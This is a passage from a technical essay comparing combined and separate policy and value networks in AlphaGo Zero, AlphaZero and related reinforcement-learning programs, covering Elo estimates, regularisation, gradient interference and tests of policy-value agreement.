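or 97 points from 100 games. Combining also reduced the value error but made the move predictions slightly less accurate.

The drop in move accuracy is weak evidence that the policy got worse. All four networks had learned from self-play, so this test measured how closely they resembled human professionals, not how well they played. In another experiment in the same paper, a 20-block network trained on human games matched the professionals' moves 54.3% of the time. AlphaGo Zero's 20-block network matched only 49.0% after three days of self-play, yet it played much better. A better test would measure how well each design predicted the search policy in self-play games it had not trained on, but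 the paper doesn't report this.

Using a fixed set of games kept differences in training data out of the comparison, but it also left out one likely advantage of the combined network. In normal training, a faster network can play more self-play games per day and so produce more data. In *AlphaGo Zero*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, the only benefit Silver and Hassabis (2017) mentioned was that a single network could be "trained and evaluated more efficiently". The paper itself attributes the 600 points partly to efficiency, but says the more important reason is that training for two objectives regularises the network, which discourages features that fit only the training examples.

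### How much of the gain was speed?

The heads are small, so two separate networks take about twice as much calculation to run as a combined one. AlphaGo Zero's search uses both outputs for every new position, so it searched fewer positions with separate networks when the time per move was fixed.

In self-play, AlphaGo Zero completed 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds. At that speed, it would complete about 20,000 in five seconds, and a program that took twice as long per position would complete about 10,000.

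Silver and colleagues did not measure how much this difference affected play, but tests of another program allow a rough estimate. Researchers at Facebook built ELF OpenGo, an open-source version of AlphaZero for Go, whose network has the same number of blocks and filters as AlphaGo Zero's smaller network. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) had the program play itself, with one side running twice as many simulations as the other. Doubling the simulations added about 200 Elo overall, in tests ranging from 800 to 25,600 simulations per move.

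If the separate networks halved the search, roughly 200 of the 600 points could have come from speed. The other 400 would still give the combined network an expected score of 91%. This estimate draws on two different programs and depends on several assumptions.

First, it assumes that a doubling is worth the same in both programs and at every search length. Within ELF OpenGo, the benefit varied. The side with the longer search won 80–90% of its games as White but 55–75% as Black, and the benefit as Black almost disappeared in the longest searches. White's compensation of 7.5 points may explain part of the difference. DeepMind's comparison was probably near the upper end of the range of search lengths that Tian and colleagues tested. If the side with the longer search won 85% of its games as White and 52% as Black at that length, it would score 68.5% overall, a gain of only about 135 Elo.

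The estimate also assumes that the second network halved the amount of search. If the hardware had spare capacity and could run some of the extra calculations in parallel, the reduction would have been smaller.

A different search could also have reduced the slowdown from using separate networks. *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) notes that the first AlphaGo used its policy network only for positions that became branching points in the tree. Many positions never do, and a program with separate networks can evaluate those without calculating a policy. But DeepMind tested the separate networks with a search designed for a combined network, and this pairing may have caused some of the slowdown.

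Speed is unlikely to explain the whole gain, however. At 200 Elo per doubling, 600 points would require three doublings, so the separate pair would have had to take eight times as long as the single network. Two networks of the same size should take only about twice as long as one. Even at 400 Elo per doubling, the top of the range for White in ELF OpenGo, one doubling would leave 200 points unexplained.

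A residual trunk with 39 layers, by contrast, needs roughly three times as much computation as a convolutional one with 12, so the residual networks probably gained their 600 points while searching fewer positions.

### The case for regularisation

Silver and colleagues wrote that the two objectives push the network towards "a common representation that supports multiple use cases". They didn't describe the mechanism in detail, but the two training targets suggest how it could work.

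A separate value network with 20 blocks has more than 22 million weights, but in this experiment it had only 2 million game results to learn from. The training schedule allowed for up to 800,000 steps. If each step used 2,048 positions, as in the main AlphaGo Zero runs, training would have used each game's result about 800 times. That would have given the network many chances to memorise results, as the 2016 value network did. For example, it could have learned to recognise a game by an unusual group of stones that stays on the board for 100 moves.

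Recognising the game helps the policy much less, because the policy's target changes from position to position. Training the policy therefore favours features that are useful across many games, such as whether a group is in danger of capture. In a combined network, the value head has to use the same features. A group in danger matters for both the next move and the result, so the value head may learn to use such features instead of memorising games.

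The reduced value error fits the regularisation explanation, because DeepMind measured it on professional games that none of the networks had trained on. However, the same result would also be expected if training the policy had helped the trunk learn useful features that value training alone would have produced slowly, even if the separate value network had not overfitted at all. Telling these explanations apart would require each design's value error on its training games as well as on new ones. A large gap between the two errors for the separate network and a small gap for the combined one would point to regularisation, but the paper doesn't give the training errors.

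Another useful test would pair the combined network's value output with the separate network's policy output, then do the reverse, using an equal number of simulations. This would show how much of the extra strength came from the better value output. Without such a test, the roughly 400 points that the speed estimate leaves unexplained can't be attributed to regularisation with much confidence.

The comparison also used only one network of each design. Retraining a design from different random starting parameters could change its rating somewhat, although a 600-point gap is hard to dismiss as chance.

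### Learning values from human games

DeepMind's experiment with the KGS games provides some support for regularisation. The combined network, trained with a weight of 0.01 on the value loss, overfitted far less than the 2016 value network:

| Network | Value error in training | Value error in testing | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate value network, 2016 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 95% |
| Combined network, 2017 | 0.177 | 0.185 | 5% |

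The last column, the percentage increase in error from training to testing, is the safest to compare because it doesn't depend on the scale of the errors. The increase was far smaller for the combined network. The errors themselves are harder to compare, because the 2016 errors may be on a different scale from the 2017 ones. The graphs in the 2017 paper show squared errors divided by four, so they run from 0 to 1. On that scale, a network that gave every position a value of 0 would have an error of 0.25, which is lower than the 2016 error of 0.37.

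Besides sharing layers, the later network was deeper, had residual blocks, and was trained with a much lower weight on the value loss. That lower weight could have reduced overfitting even in a separate value network. Multiplying the value loss by 0.01 leaves the penalty on large parameters, c‖θ‖², unchanged, so the penalty becomes 100 times stronger relative to the value loss. This makes it harder for training to produce the large parameters that memorising can require.

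In a combined network, the low weight also makes the trunk learn mainly from the policy. The value head then has to predict results from features learned for choosing moves, and it has limited room to memorise games. This would be a benefit of sharing, but it depends on both the shared trunk and the low weight.

A combined network with the value loss at full weight and a separate value network with the value loss weighted at 0.01 would have separated these effects, but Silver and colleagues report neither for the human games. Their four-way comparison is better evidence about sharing because every design used the same data and the same loss weights. They could give the value loss full weight in that comparison because they had more data.

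### Training for one target at a time

If a second objective makes a network better, then removing one should make the program weaker. Wang (2021), in *Searching by learning*, tested this on 5 × 5 and 6 × 6 boards with Othello, Connect Four and Gobang, where the first player to get four stones in a row wins. Every network had a policy head and a value head, and the networks differed only in the loss they were trained to reduce, which was the policy loss alone, the value loss alone, the sum of the two as in AlphaZero, or their product.

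For each game and board size, Wang trained eight networks with each loss. The 32 final networks and a random player then played a round-robin tournament with 20 games per pairing.

| Game | Loss that produced the strongest players |
|---|---|
| Othello, 5 × 5 | Little difference |
| Othello, 6 × 6 | Value only |
| Connect Four, 5 × 5 | Value only |
| Connect Four, 6 × 6 | Value only |
| Gobang | Policy only, most clearly on the 6 × 6 board |

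The usual sum of the two losses was not clearly the best training target in any of these games. It is especially surprising that programs trained only on the value target beat those trained on both, because their policy head received no training signal and so gave the search poor move probabilities.

The small boards may explain this. The programs ran 100 simulations per move, and a player on a 6 × 6 Connect Four board never has more than six legal moves, so the search can try them all without much guidance from the policy. A 6 × 6 Gobang board starts with 36 legal moves, so a trained policy can save much more work. Policy-only training did best in that game. In full-size Go, which has many more legal moves, an untrained policy would be a much greater handicap.

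Wang's training losses also show why a lower value error doesn't always mean stronger play. In 5 × 5 Othello, the value loss fell to about 0.2 when the network trained on the value alone, but to almost 0 when it trained on the sum. The value loss also fell further with the sum in 5 × 5 Connect Four, but the value-only networks won the tournament. Each network's loss was measured on games it had played against itself, which can become easy to predict if they become repetitive. DeepMind's value errors are more informative in this respect because all four designs were evaluated on the same human games.

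These experiments show that adding the second objective doesn't reliably improve play in small games, though Wang still considered the sum of the two objectives a reasonable default when nothing else is known about a game. Because every network had a shared trunk, the experiments don't compare combined networks with separate ones.

### Later comparisons

No published study appears to have repeated DeepMind's comparison in full-size Go, chess or shogi while giving separate and combined networks the same number of simulations. Two later studies made similar comparisons in smaller games, and neither found that sharing a network made the program stronger once differences in speed were excluded.

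In *First-Order Problem Solving through Neural MCTS based Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Kadam and Lieberherr (2021) used a variant of AlphaZero to solve a puzzle posed as a two-player game. One player has seven jars and seven test drops to find the highest rung of a ladder from which a jar can fall without breaking. The other player decides whether each jar breaks. There are 128 possible answers, and seven yes-or-no tests can distinguish at most 128, so the first player has to halve the range with every drop.

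Both designs ran 25 simulations per move, and Xu and colleagues trained each one 15 times. They counted a fault whenever a player gave up a winning position and the opponent took advantage. The combined network learned to play without faults, but faults kept reappearing later in training. With separate networks, play stayed faultless once it became so. Xu and colleagues attributed the instability to interference between the two objectives.

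Both setups ran the same number of simulations, so the combined network did not have the speed advantage it had in DeepMind's test. However, the separate networks had about twice as many parameters, and a puzzle with a simple halving strategy is very different from Go. The networks also used only fully connected layers, without the filters that help a Go network recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board.

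A more recent experiment used Go on a 9 × 9 board. Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained programs by self-play without any tree search. Their network predicts move probabilities and a separate value for each move. They compared a shared trunk with two separate trunks by measuring how often each version beat the same fixed opponent:

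| Simulator evaluations in training | Shared trunk | Separate trunks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 53% | 61% |
| 400 million | 80% | 85% |
| 600 million | 85% | 87% |
| 800 million | 89% | 89% |

Given the same amount of simulated play, the separate trunks learned faster at first, and the shared trunk caught up by the end. But the separate version took about twice as long to train per evaluation. With equal computing time, the shared version had reached 80% when the separate version was at 61%, and 89% when the separate version was at 85%. Ota and colleagues therefore preferred the shared trunk for its efficiency. They also tried sharing the output head between the policy and the values, which worked substantially worse.

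This supports DeepMind's explanation based on speed, but not its claim that sharing also improves what the network learns. The training data may explain why the findings differ. DeepMind's four networks trained on a fixed set of games, so a separate value network had many chances to memorise the results. Ota and colleagues' networks kept playing new games and discarded the old ones after each round of training, so there was much less memorisation for regularisation to prevent.

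## When the two objectives interfere

Interference occurs when parameter changes that serve one training objective harm another. In a combined network, it arises in the trunk, because each head's own parameters receive an error signal from only one loss. Xu and colleagues blamed interference for the recurring faults in their combined network. In Ota and colleagues' Go experiment, separate trunks learned faster at first.

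### Two gradients in one trunk

Every trunk parameter has one gradient from the policy loss and another from the value loss, and training updates the parameter using their sum. Suppose the trunk has two parameters and the gradient of the policy loss is (2, 1). With a step size of 0.01 and no value loss, gradient descent changes the parameters by (−0.02, −0.01), which changes the policy loss by about 2 × (−0.02) + 1 × (−0.01) = −0.05.

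Adding a value loss can speed this up or undo it:

| Value gradient | Weight on value loss | Change in parameters | Change in policy loss | Change in value loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (−0.03, −0.03) | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| (−4, 1) | 1 | (+0.02, −0.02) | +0.02 | −0.10 |
| (−4, 1) | 0.5 | (0, −0.015) | −0.015 | −0.015 |

In the first row, both losses fall faster than either would alone. In the second row, the value loss pushes the first parameter up while the policy loss pushes it down. The value loss has the stronger effect, so the policy gets worse.

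The two cases differ in the sign of the gradients' dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4 in the first row and 2 × (−4) + 1 × 1 = −7 in the second. A small gradient step on one loss also lowers the other when the dot product is positive, and the objectives interfere when it is negative. Mild interference only slows the policy's improvement, but in the second row the policy loss rises because −7 outweighs the policy's own contribution of 2² + 1² = 5.

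The sum of the two losses still falls by 0.08 in the second row, so a developer who watched only the total would not notice the conflict. Halving the weight on the value loss lets both outputs improve, but much more slowly than in separate networks, where the policy loss would fall by 0.05 and the value loss by 0.17. Separate networks remove the conflict, but they also lose the benefit of sharing shown in the first row.

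In a real trunk, the gradients change with every batch of examples, so the two objectives can interfere without a lasting conflict. If one objective's gradient varies randomly from batch to batch, it keeps moving the shared parameters, and the other output has to keep readjusting.

### Robots and video games give different answers

Most research on interference comes from reinforcement learning without tree search. Many of the programs studied use PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an actor-critic method that limits how much one update can change the action probabilities. The policy learns from the advantage, which is the reward that follows an action minus the value function's prediction.

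Separate policy and value networks seem to work better for simulated robots. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) trained more than 250,000 agents to move five simulated bodies, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid. They varied over 50 design choices in groups, picking the settings within each group at random, and compared the scores that the best 5% of configurations reached with each option. Separate networks did better on four of the five bodies. This comparison used only some of the agents, but the random settings make the result less likely to depend on one particular configuration.

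Separate networks can also have different sizes. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that a wide value network did not hurt performance, but a policy network that was too wide or too narrow could do much worse. On the simulated cheetah, 16 to 32 units per layer worked best for the policy and 256 for the value.

Video games played from images gave the opposite result. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2020) compared PPO with a shared network and PPO with two separate networks on Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels. With separate networks, learning was drastically worse, and agents made no visible progress in many of the games. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the size of the input matters. A robot's input is a short list of measurements, so a network needs to learn little to interpret it. A network that plays from images first has to learn to recognise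 the objects on the screen, and it seems to learn much of this from the value loss.

### Sharing features without constant interference

Cobbe and colleagues designed Phasic Policy Gradient (PPG) to keep this benefit while avoiding most of the interference. PPG has separate policy and value networks, and adds a second value head to the policy network. No part of the program uses this head's predictions, but training it gives the policy network features that are useful for predicting rewards.

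Training alternates between two phases:

1. In the policy phase, the program plays, trains the policy network with PPO and trains the value network on its own loss. It repeats this 32 times and stores the positions it reaches.
2. In the auxiliary phase, it goes through the stored positions six times, training the spare value head and the layers beneath it. It also gives the value network more training.

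The policy network's loss in the auxiliary phase is

½(spare head's value − target)² + β · KL(old policy, new policy),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the two are identical. In the AlphaGo Zero example, it is the 0.09 of the policy loss that training could remove. With β at 1, the second term lets the layers change as long as the action probabilities stay about the same.

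At the published settings, 32 rounds of play amount to about 2.1 million game steps, so a run of 100 million steps contains fewer than 50 auxiliary phases. Between those phases, the value loss doesn't affect the policy network. More frequent auxiliary phases made the program perform worse, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to interference with the policy.

PPG needed fewer game steps than PPO to learn nearly every Procgen game. The team had already tuned the weight between PPO's two losses and the number of passes over its data, so a poorly chosen weight is unlikely to explain the gap.

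The extra parameters of a second network don't explain much of the benefit either. Cobbe and colleagues also built PPG with a single network, blocking the value loss's gradient at the last shared layer during the policy phase and letting it through during the auxiliary phase. This version did almost as well as the two-network version, so controlling when the value loss can change the shared layers was enough to get most of the benefit.

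Some of PPG's advantage comes from training the two outputs for different numbers of passes over the same data. PPO worked best with three passes over each batch. In PPG, one pass was almost always enough for the policy, while extra training for the value and the spare head helped up to about six passes. Cobbe and colleagues concluded that PPO had needed its extra passes to train the value, and that the policy had received them too only because it shared a network with the value. This problem would remain even if the two gradients never conflicted.

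### A noisier gradient for the policy

A second explanation is random variation in the gradients. In *DNA*, Aitchison and Sweetser (2022) measured this noise while training a program on three Atari games. They estimated the average gradient from a large batch. The noise in a single example was typically 220.5 times as long as the average gradient for the policy and 17.5 times as long for the value, which makes the policy gradient 12.6 times as noisy relative to its average.

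Averaging over more examples reduces noise only by the square root of their number. For the noise to be no larger than the average gradient, a batch would need about 220.5², or 49,000, independent examples for the policy and about 17.5², or 300, for the value, so a batch size that suits one output is a poor choice for the other.

Aitchison and Sweetser used a simpler task to test whether noise in one objective can damage another. They trained one network to learn both sin(5x) and cos(5x) from noisy examples, and two separate networks, with the same total number of parameters, to learn one function each. As the noise in the sine examples grew, the shared network's error on the cosine eventually rose, while the separate cosine network's did not. With fewer layers, sharing made little difference.

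DNA (Dual Network Architecture) gives the policy and the value separate networks with their own training settings. The policy network trains on batches of 2,048 examples and the value network on batches of 512. The estimates of future reward used to train the value network depend more on rewards from later in the game, which vary more. Those used to train the policy network depend more on the value network's predictions, which vary less but may be systematically wrong. After each round, the policy network learns to reproduce the value network's predictions through an extra head, with a penalty for changing its action probabilities. As in PPG, this transfers useful features to the policy network.

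The team removed parts of DNA and tested the results on five Atari games:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full DNA | 252 |
| Without the transfer of features | 226 |
| Same batch size for everything | 195 |
| Same estimate of future reward for both | 191 |
| Basic PPO, one network | 81 |

The large gap between the first and last rows can't be attributed to separation alone, because basic PPO also lacks the other changes and has a smaller network. A fairer comparison, on all 57 games in the Atari set, used a PPO network with about as many parameters as DNA's two networks combined. The median score was 207 for DNA and 155 for PPO, where 100 represents a human player. These figures come from one training run per game, and the two methods still differed in their settings.

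Some of those settings helped only with separate networks. When Aitchison and Sweetser gave PPO the same two estimates of future reward, its performance fell. Separation may therefore help partly because it lets developers tune each task on its own.

The noise measurements are not enough to determine how much the policy's noise would disturb a shared trunk. They come from a program whose networks were already separate, and they compare each gradient's noise only with that gradient's own length. The disturbance would also depend on the absolute sizes of the two gradients after their losses are weighted.

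On Procgen, DNA's average normalised score was 0.65, above PPO's 0.49 but below PPG's 0.75. Aitchison and Sweetser had expected PPG to have an advantage there, because it stores a large number of past positions from many levels, while DNA trains only on the latest ones.

### Value features that fail on new levels

In the Procgen game Ninja, the player moves right through a level to reach a goal worth 10 points. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) compares two levels that begin with essentially the same scene but have different backgrounds. The correct action is the same in both, but a PPO agent took 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other.

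Suppose one level gives a reward of 10 after 24 steps and another gives the same reward after 50. If each step of delay reduces the reward's value by 0.1%, as in PPG's settings, the start of the shorter level is worth 10 × 0.999²⁴, or 9.76, and the start of the longer one is worth 10 × 0.999⁵⁰, or 9.51. The player can't see how long a level is, so to predict both values accurately, the network has to recognise the level, for example by its background colour. This lowers the value loss in training but doesn't help the policy choose actions. If the policy comes to depend on the same features, it may choose badly when a new level has a familiar colour.

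Raileanu and Fergus built DAAC, a program with separate policy and value networks. Like PPG, it trains the policy network to make a second prediction, but the target is the advantage of an action instead of the value of the position. The length of a level affects the value of every position in it, whereas the advantage compares one action with the policy's usual play from the same position. A further version, IDAAC, adds a network trained to tell which of two observations came first, and trains the policy network to learn features that make this impossible.

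The programs trained on 200 levels of each game and then played levels from the full range. In these results, which average ten runs, PPO's score is 100:

| Program | Training levels | Test levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG was better on the levels it had trained on, while DAAC and IDAAC were better in testing. This is what the argument predicts, since PPG's policy network learns to predict values and DAAC's does not. The test scores varied by about 6 points between runs, so the difference between DAAC and IDAAC is too small to be strong evidence that either is better.

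Raileanu and Fergus compared DAAC with two variants on four games, and the results help to identify the cause. One variant kept separate networks but trained the policy network to predict the value instead of the advantage. The other used a single network for the policy, the value and the advantage. Both did worse than DAAC on the games' test levels. Separate networks were therefore not enough, because the policy network still learned features that didn't generalise when it was also trained to predict the value.

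Their other evidence is weaker. They trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that the agents with higher value loss played better on new levels. But the number of training levels could explain both the higher loss and the better play. More levels are harder to memorise, which raises the value loss, and they also give the policy more varied practice.

### What carries over to chess and Go

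The noise argument is much weaker for AlphaZero, because its policy learns from a search. In that example, where the raw policy is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), training toward the search policy pushes the moves' scores in the direction (+0.2, −0.1, −0.1), whoever wins the game.

A policy that learned from results, as the first AlphaGo's self-play policy did, would instead get a push of (+0.5, −0.3, −0.2) if it played the first move and won. If it played the same move and lost, the push would be (−0.5, +0.3, +0.2), even if a blunder 100 moves later caused the loss. The push from a search policy also varies somewhat between searches, but it doesn't reverse with the result of one game.

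AlphaZero's value output still learns from game results, scored 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the player to move wins 60% of the time from a position and otherwise loses, the best prediction is 0.2, which is too low by 0.8 after each win and too high by 1.2 after each loss. These errors cancel out on average, so once the network predicts 0.2, all the training signal from this position is noise. So in AlphaZero, the value gradient may well be noisier than the policy gradient, the reverse of what Aitchison and Sweetser measured in Atari. Also training the value output on the value estimate recorded during self-play, as Leela does, should reduce this noise.

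Training the policy on search results also weakens one argument for sharing a network. On Procgen, a policy network trained without the value loss often failed to learn, which Raileanu and Fergus attribute to the sparse and noisy signal the policy gets from rewards. AlphaZero's policy gets a much richer signal, with a target probability for every legal move in every stored position. A separate policy network can learn a great deal from this signal, as it did when DeepMind trained separate policy and value networks. The combined network was still about 600 Elo stronger.

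The two objectives may also interfere because the policy and value heads need different information. Suppose two Go positions have the same unsettled fight in one corner, but Black is far ahead overall in the first position and far behind in the second. The best move may be the same in both, while the value for Black should be close to +1 in the first and −1 in the second. The policy head needs detail about the fight, and the value head needs an accurate count of the whole board. A trunk with limited capacity might have to represent one less accurately to represent the other better.

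However, this problem differs from the one in Ninja because Go and chess players can see the whole board. A network can therefore, in principle, calculate the value from the position without recognising which game it came from. The features it needs, such as which groups will survive, apply to new games and often also matter for choosing the next move.

A network can still memorise when data is scarce, as the first AlphaGo's value network did, because positions from the same game share a result. Scenes from the same Ninja level similarly share a length, and Raileanu and Fergus found signs that more data reduces memorising there. When an agent trained on 200 levels moved through a level, its value predictions rose almost in a straight line, which suggests that it had learned the level's length. The predictions of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not follow this pattern.

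Shared layers can pass memorised features from the value head to the policy head, as Raileanu and Fergus argue happens in Procgen. They can also reduce memorisation in the value head, and Silver and colleagues argue for something like this effect in Go. Which effect dominates probably depends on how strongly each loss shapes the shared layers. A policy loss with a detailed target in every position influences the features more than one that depends on noisy rewards.

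PPG's advice on reusing data also seems to reverse for the fixed set of human Go games. In PPG, the value function could learn from the same data more times than the policy could, but on the Go games the value function overfitted first.

Researchers could test for interference in board games directly by recording the dot product of the two objectives' gradients throughout AlphaZero-style training. Playing strength is a less direct measure because it also depends on speed, network size and overfitting. DeepMind's combined network was slightly worse at predicting professionals' moves, but mild interference is only one possible reason.

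### AlphaStar and the opponent's hidden units

In some programs, the reasons to separate the policy and value outputs have little to do with conflicting gradients. In AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, the value function received information that was withheld from the policy.

A StarCraft player sees only the enemy units that their own units can see. The winner is hard to predict from this view because it may conceal a large army or a small one. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) therefore let the value function use both players' observations during training. This made its predictions less variable, which gave the policy a steadier signal about which actions had helped.

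In a simplified test against fixed opponents, AlphaStar won 82% of its games on average when the value function received the opponent's observations during training, and 22% when it did not. Against human players, AlphaStar chose its actions from the policy without tree search, so it no longer needed the value function. It used only 55 million of its 139 million training weights in play.

The policy could not use layers that processed the opponent's observations, because those observations would be missing in a real match, so at least that part of the value function had to stay separate. AlphaStar's policy and value function were still trained partly together. Vinyals and colleagues added the policy and value losses together, as in AlphaGo Zero. In announcing an earlier version, DeepMind (2019) had described a policy head and a "centralised value baseline" as parts of the same model.

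Neither condition holds in chess or Go. Both players see the same board, so there is no hidden information to give a value function, and tree search needs value estimates throughout the game.

### Monty, a chess engine with two networks

Monty (2025), an open-source chess engine, is a closer comparison with Leela. It uses tree search but has separate policy and value networks, and its source code includes a training program for each. Its documentation doesn't explain why the networks are separate, but the project's history illustrates a practical benefit.

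The Monty engine at first trained its value networks on outside data and its policy on data it generated itself. According to an early project page, the developers later discarded those networks and started again. The new self-play games began with a policy that gave every legal move the same probability and a value that simply counted the pieces. From then on, Monty trained only on its own data. Version 1.0.0 appeared in May 2024.

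Separate networks can easily train on different data because they share no parameters. A combined network can also train on positions that have only one of the two targets, but each set of data then changes the trunk that both outputs use. Separate networks also make changes easier to test. Monty's developers require any change that affects play to pass test games, first with a short time limit and then with a longer one. Because the networks are separate, they can test a new policy network with the old value network and attribute any gain to the policy. AlphaGo Zero's test games didn't allow this because its policy and value were in one network.

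Monty also runs on ordinary processors instead of the graphics processors that Leela's large networks normally use, so the time each calculation takes matters a great deal. With two networks, an engine can skip the policy calculation for positions it rarely visits, as the first AlphaGo did. Skipping the small policy head of a combined network would save very little time.

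## Do the policy and the value agree?

AlphaZero's loss has no term that compares the policy with the value, but training links them indirectly. The policy learns from a search that uses the value, and the value learns from games played with that search. This links them mainly in positions that come up in training, so the two outputs may agree in common positions and contradict each other in rare ones.

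### Three tests of agreement

Any test of agreement needs the value after each move m, V(after m), and one test also needs the value of the current position, V(s). Both values must be from the perspective of the player to move in the current position, so the tester has to reverse the sign of the network's value for each position reached by a move.

A network passes the top-move test if the move its policy ranks first leads to the position with the highest value. Leela failed this test in the queen ending, where its raw policy ranked the drawing move first but its value was higher after the winning move.

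The whole-policy test compares all the policy's probabilities with a second set computed from the values alone. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, compute the second set, w, with the softmax function,

w(m) = e^V(after m) / (sum of the same expression over all legal moves),

and measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all moves of π(m) · log(π(m) / w(m)), where π(m) is the policy's probability for move m.

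A network passes the one-ply test if the value of the position equals its one-ply expansion,

V(s) = Σ π(m|s) · V(after m),

where π(m|s) is the policy's probability for move m in position s.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the values are 0.6 after A, 0.2 after B and −0.4 after C. The exponentials are 1.82, 1.22 and 0.67, which add up to 3.71, so w is (0.49, 0.33, 0.18). For a policy of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the divergence is

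0.7 × log(0.7 / 0.49) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.33) + 0.1 × log(0.1 / 0.18) ≈ 0.25 − 0.10 − 0.06 = 0.09.

The following four networks all give these values after A, B and C, but differ in their policy or in their value for the current position:

| Network | Policy (A, B, C) | V(s) | One-ply expansion | Top-move test | Divergence | One-ply test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.42 | Pass | 0.09 | Pass |
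| 2 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.42 | Pass | 0.09 | Fail |
| 3 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.22 | Fail | 0.29 | Pass |
| 4 | 0.49, 0.33, 0.18 | −0.50 | 0.29 | Pass | 0 | Fail |

Network 3's policy gives the highest probability to the move its values rank second, but V(s) correctly averages the move values under that policy. Network 4's policy matches its move values exactly, but V(s) predicts a probable loss. A network with a divergence of 0 always passes the top-move test, because softmax keeps the moves in the order of their values. This is the only case in which passing one test guarantees passing another.

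A network can fail the one-ply test because its value outputs are inconsistent from one move to the next, rather than because its policy and value conflict. In networks 2 and 4, even the worst move leads to a value of −0.4, so no policy could produce an average of −0.5.

The result of the one-ply test also depends on which policy weights the average. AlphaZero drew its self-play moves from the search policy, so a value that predicted those games perfectly would equal its expansion under that policy. If the search policy in the example were (0.95, 0.04, 0.01), the expansion would be 0.57, compared with 0.42 under a raw policy of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). A V(s) of 0.57 would then be correct, and the 0.15 gap would reflect how much the search improves on the raw policy.

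Under perfect play, only the best move counts, so V(s) equals the highest V(after m). The value, measured from one player's side, therefore stays the same along a line of best moves. This property is called path consistency, and a training loss can penalise departures from it. If the values along a line are 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and −0.1, all from White's side, their mean is 0.35 and their average squared distance from it is about 0.07, mostly because of the last value. The penalty that Gao and colleagues added to their Hex network did something similar over a single move. The policy affects such a penalty only by helping to determine which line counts as best play, so the penalty mainly makes the value consistent with itself.

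Path consistency is too strict for a value that predicts games between imperfect players. A value of 0.2 can be correct for such games even though each one ends at +1 or −1. The one-ply test allows for this because it only requires the changes in value to average to zero over the moves the player might choose.

### Optimal play with wrong values

Grupen and colleagues tested AlphaZero on standard and 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe and on Connect Four. These games are solved, so the true result of a position is available for comparison.

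In ordinary tic-tac-toe, the program trained on 500,000 games, with 25 simulations per move. It soon played optimally, drawing its games against a perfect opponent. Grupen and colleagues then compared the network's value estimates with the true result in every legal position. They measured the squared error, which reaches 4 when the network is certain of a win in a lost position. An error above 1 means the value has the wrong sign. The errors formed one cluster above 1 and another above 3.5, where the network was almost certain of the wrong winner.

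The errors were largest in positions that the program had rarely or never visited in training. Grupen and colleagues report that in many positions the policy chose a winning move while the value predicted a loss.

Good play can hide such errors. A program that plays well from the start rarely reaches these positions. Near the end of a game, its search can also reach finished games and use their actual results. Grupen's thesis on the same experiments, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, adds that the program played considerably worse without search, so its raw policy was not optimal either.

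The two larger games have too many positions to check, so the team looked for endgame positions that AlphaZero misjudged. They had it play itself 100,000 times in each game and forced it to choose the move with the lowest search probability, which led to positions that training had probably neglected. They kept those with a value error above 1, which left 10,241 in 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four.

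They then tested VISA-VIS, a version of AlphaZero with two changes, on the same positions. During self-play, VISA-VIS sometimes chooses its move from the value-derived policy, w, instead of the search policy. It also makes rotated, reflected and colour-swapped copies of each training position, which should all have the same value, except that swapping the colours reverses the sign. It stores the copy whose predicted value differs most from the original's.

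| Game | Program | Average divergence | Average value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe | AlphaZero | 1.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe | VISA-VIS | 0.327 | 1.20 |
| Connect Four | AlphaZero | 0.975 | 2.36 |
| Connect Four | VISA-VIS | 0.425 | 1.29 |

The divergence fell by 76% in 4 × 4 tic-tac-toe and 56.5% in Connect Four, and the value error fell by 55% and 45%, respectively. The remaining errors are large. If every error were the same size, an error of 2.63 would mean rating a won position at about −0.62, and an error of 1.20 would mean rating it at about −0.10, which still has the wrong sign.

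The comparison also favours VISA-VIS, because the team selected these positions for AlphaZero's mistakes. They required AlphaZero's average error to be above 1 but set no condition on the error of VISA-VIS. A separately trained AlphaZero network that was not used to select the positions would have been a useful control.

The results for ordinary tic-tac-toe don't have this problem, because they cover every legal position. VISA-VIS roughly halved the divergence. The share of positions with an error above 3 fell from about 4% to 0.6%, and the average error in the generalisation test fell from 1.44 to 0.64. Some of this improvement may come simply from training on transformed copies, as AlphaGo Zero did.

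Work on larger networks supports the link between rare positions and poor values. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, compared AlphaZero's values in Connect Four with those of an exact solver. AlphaZero's error tended to be higher for rarer positions, even though these usually came later in the game and took the solver much less time. Larger networks had lower errors.

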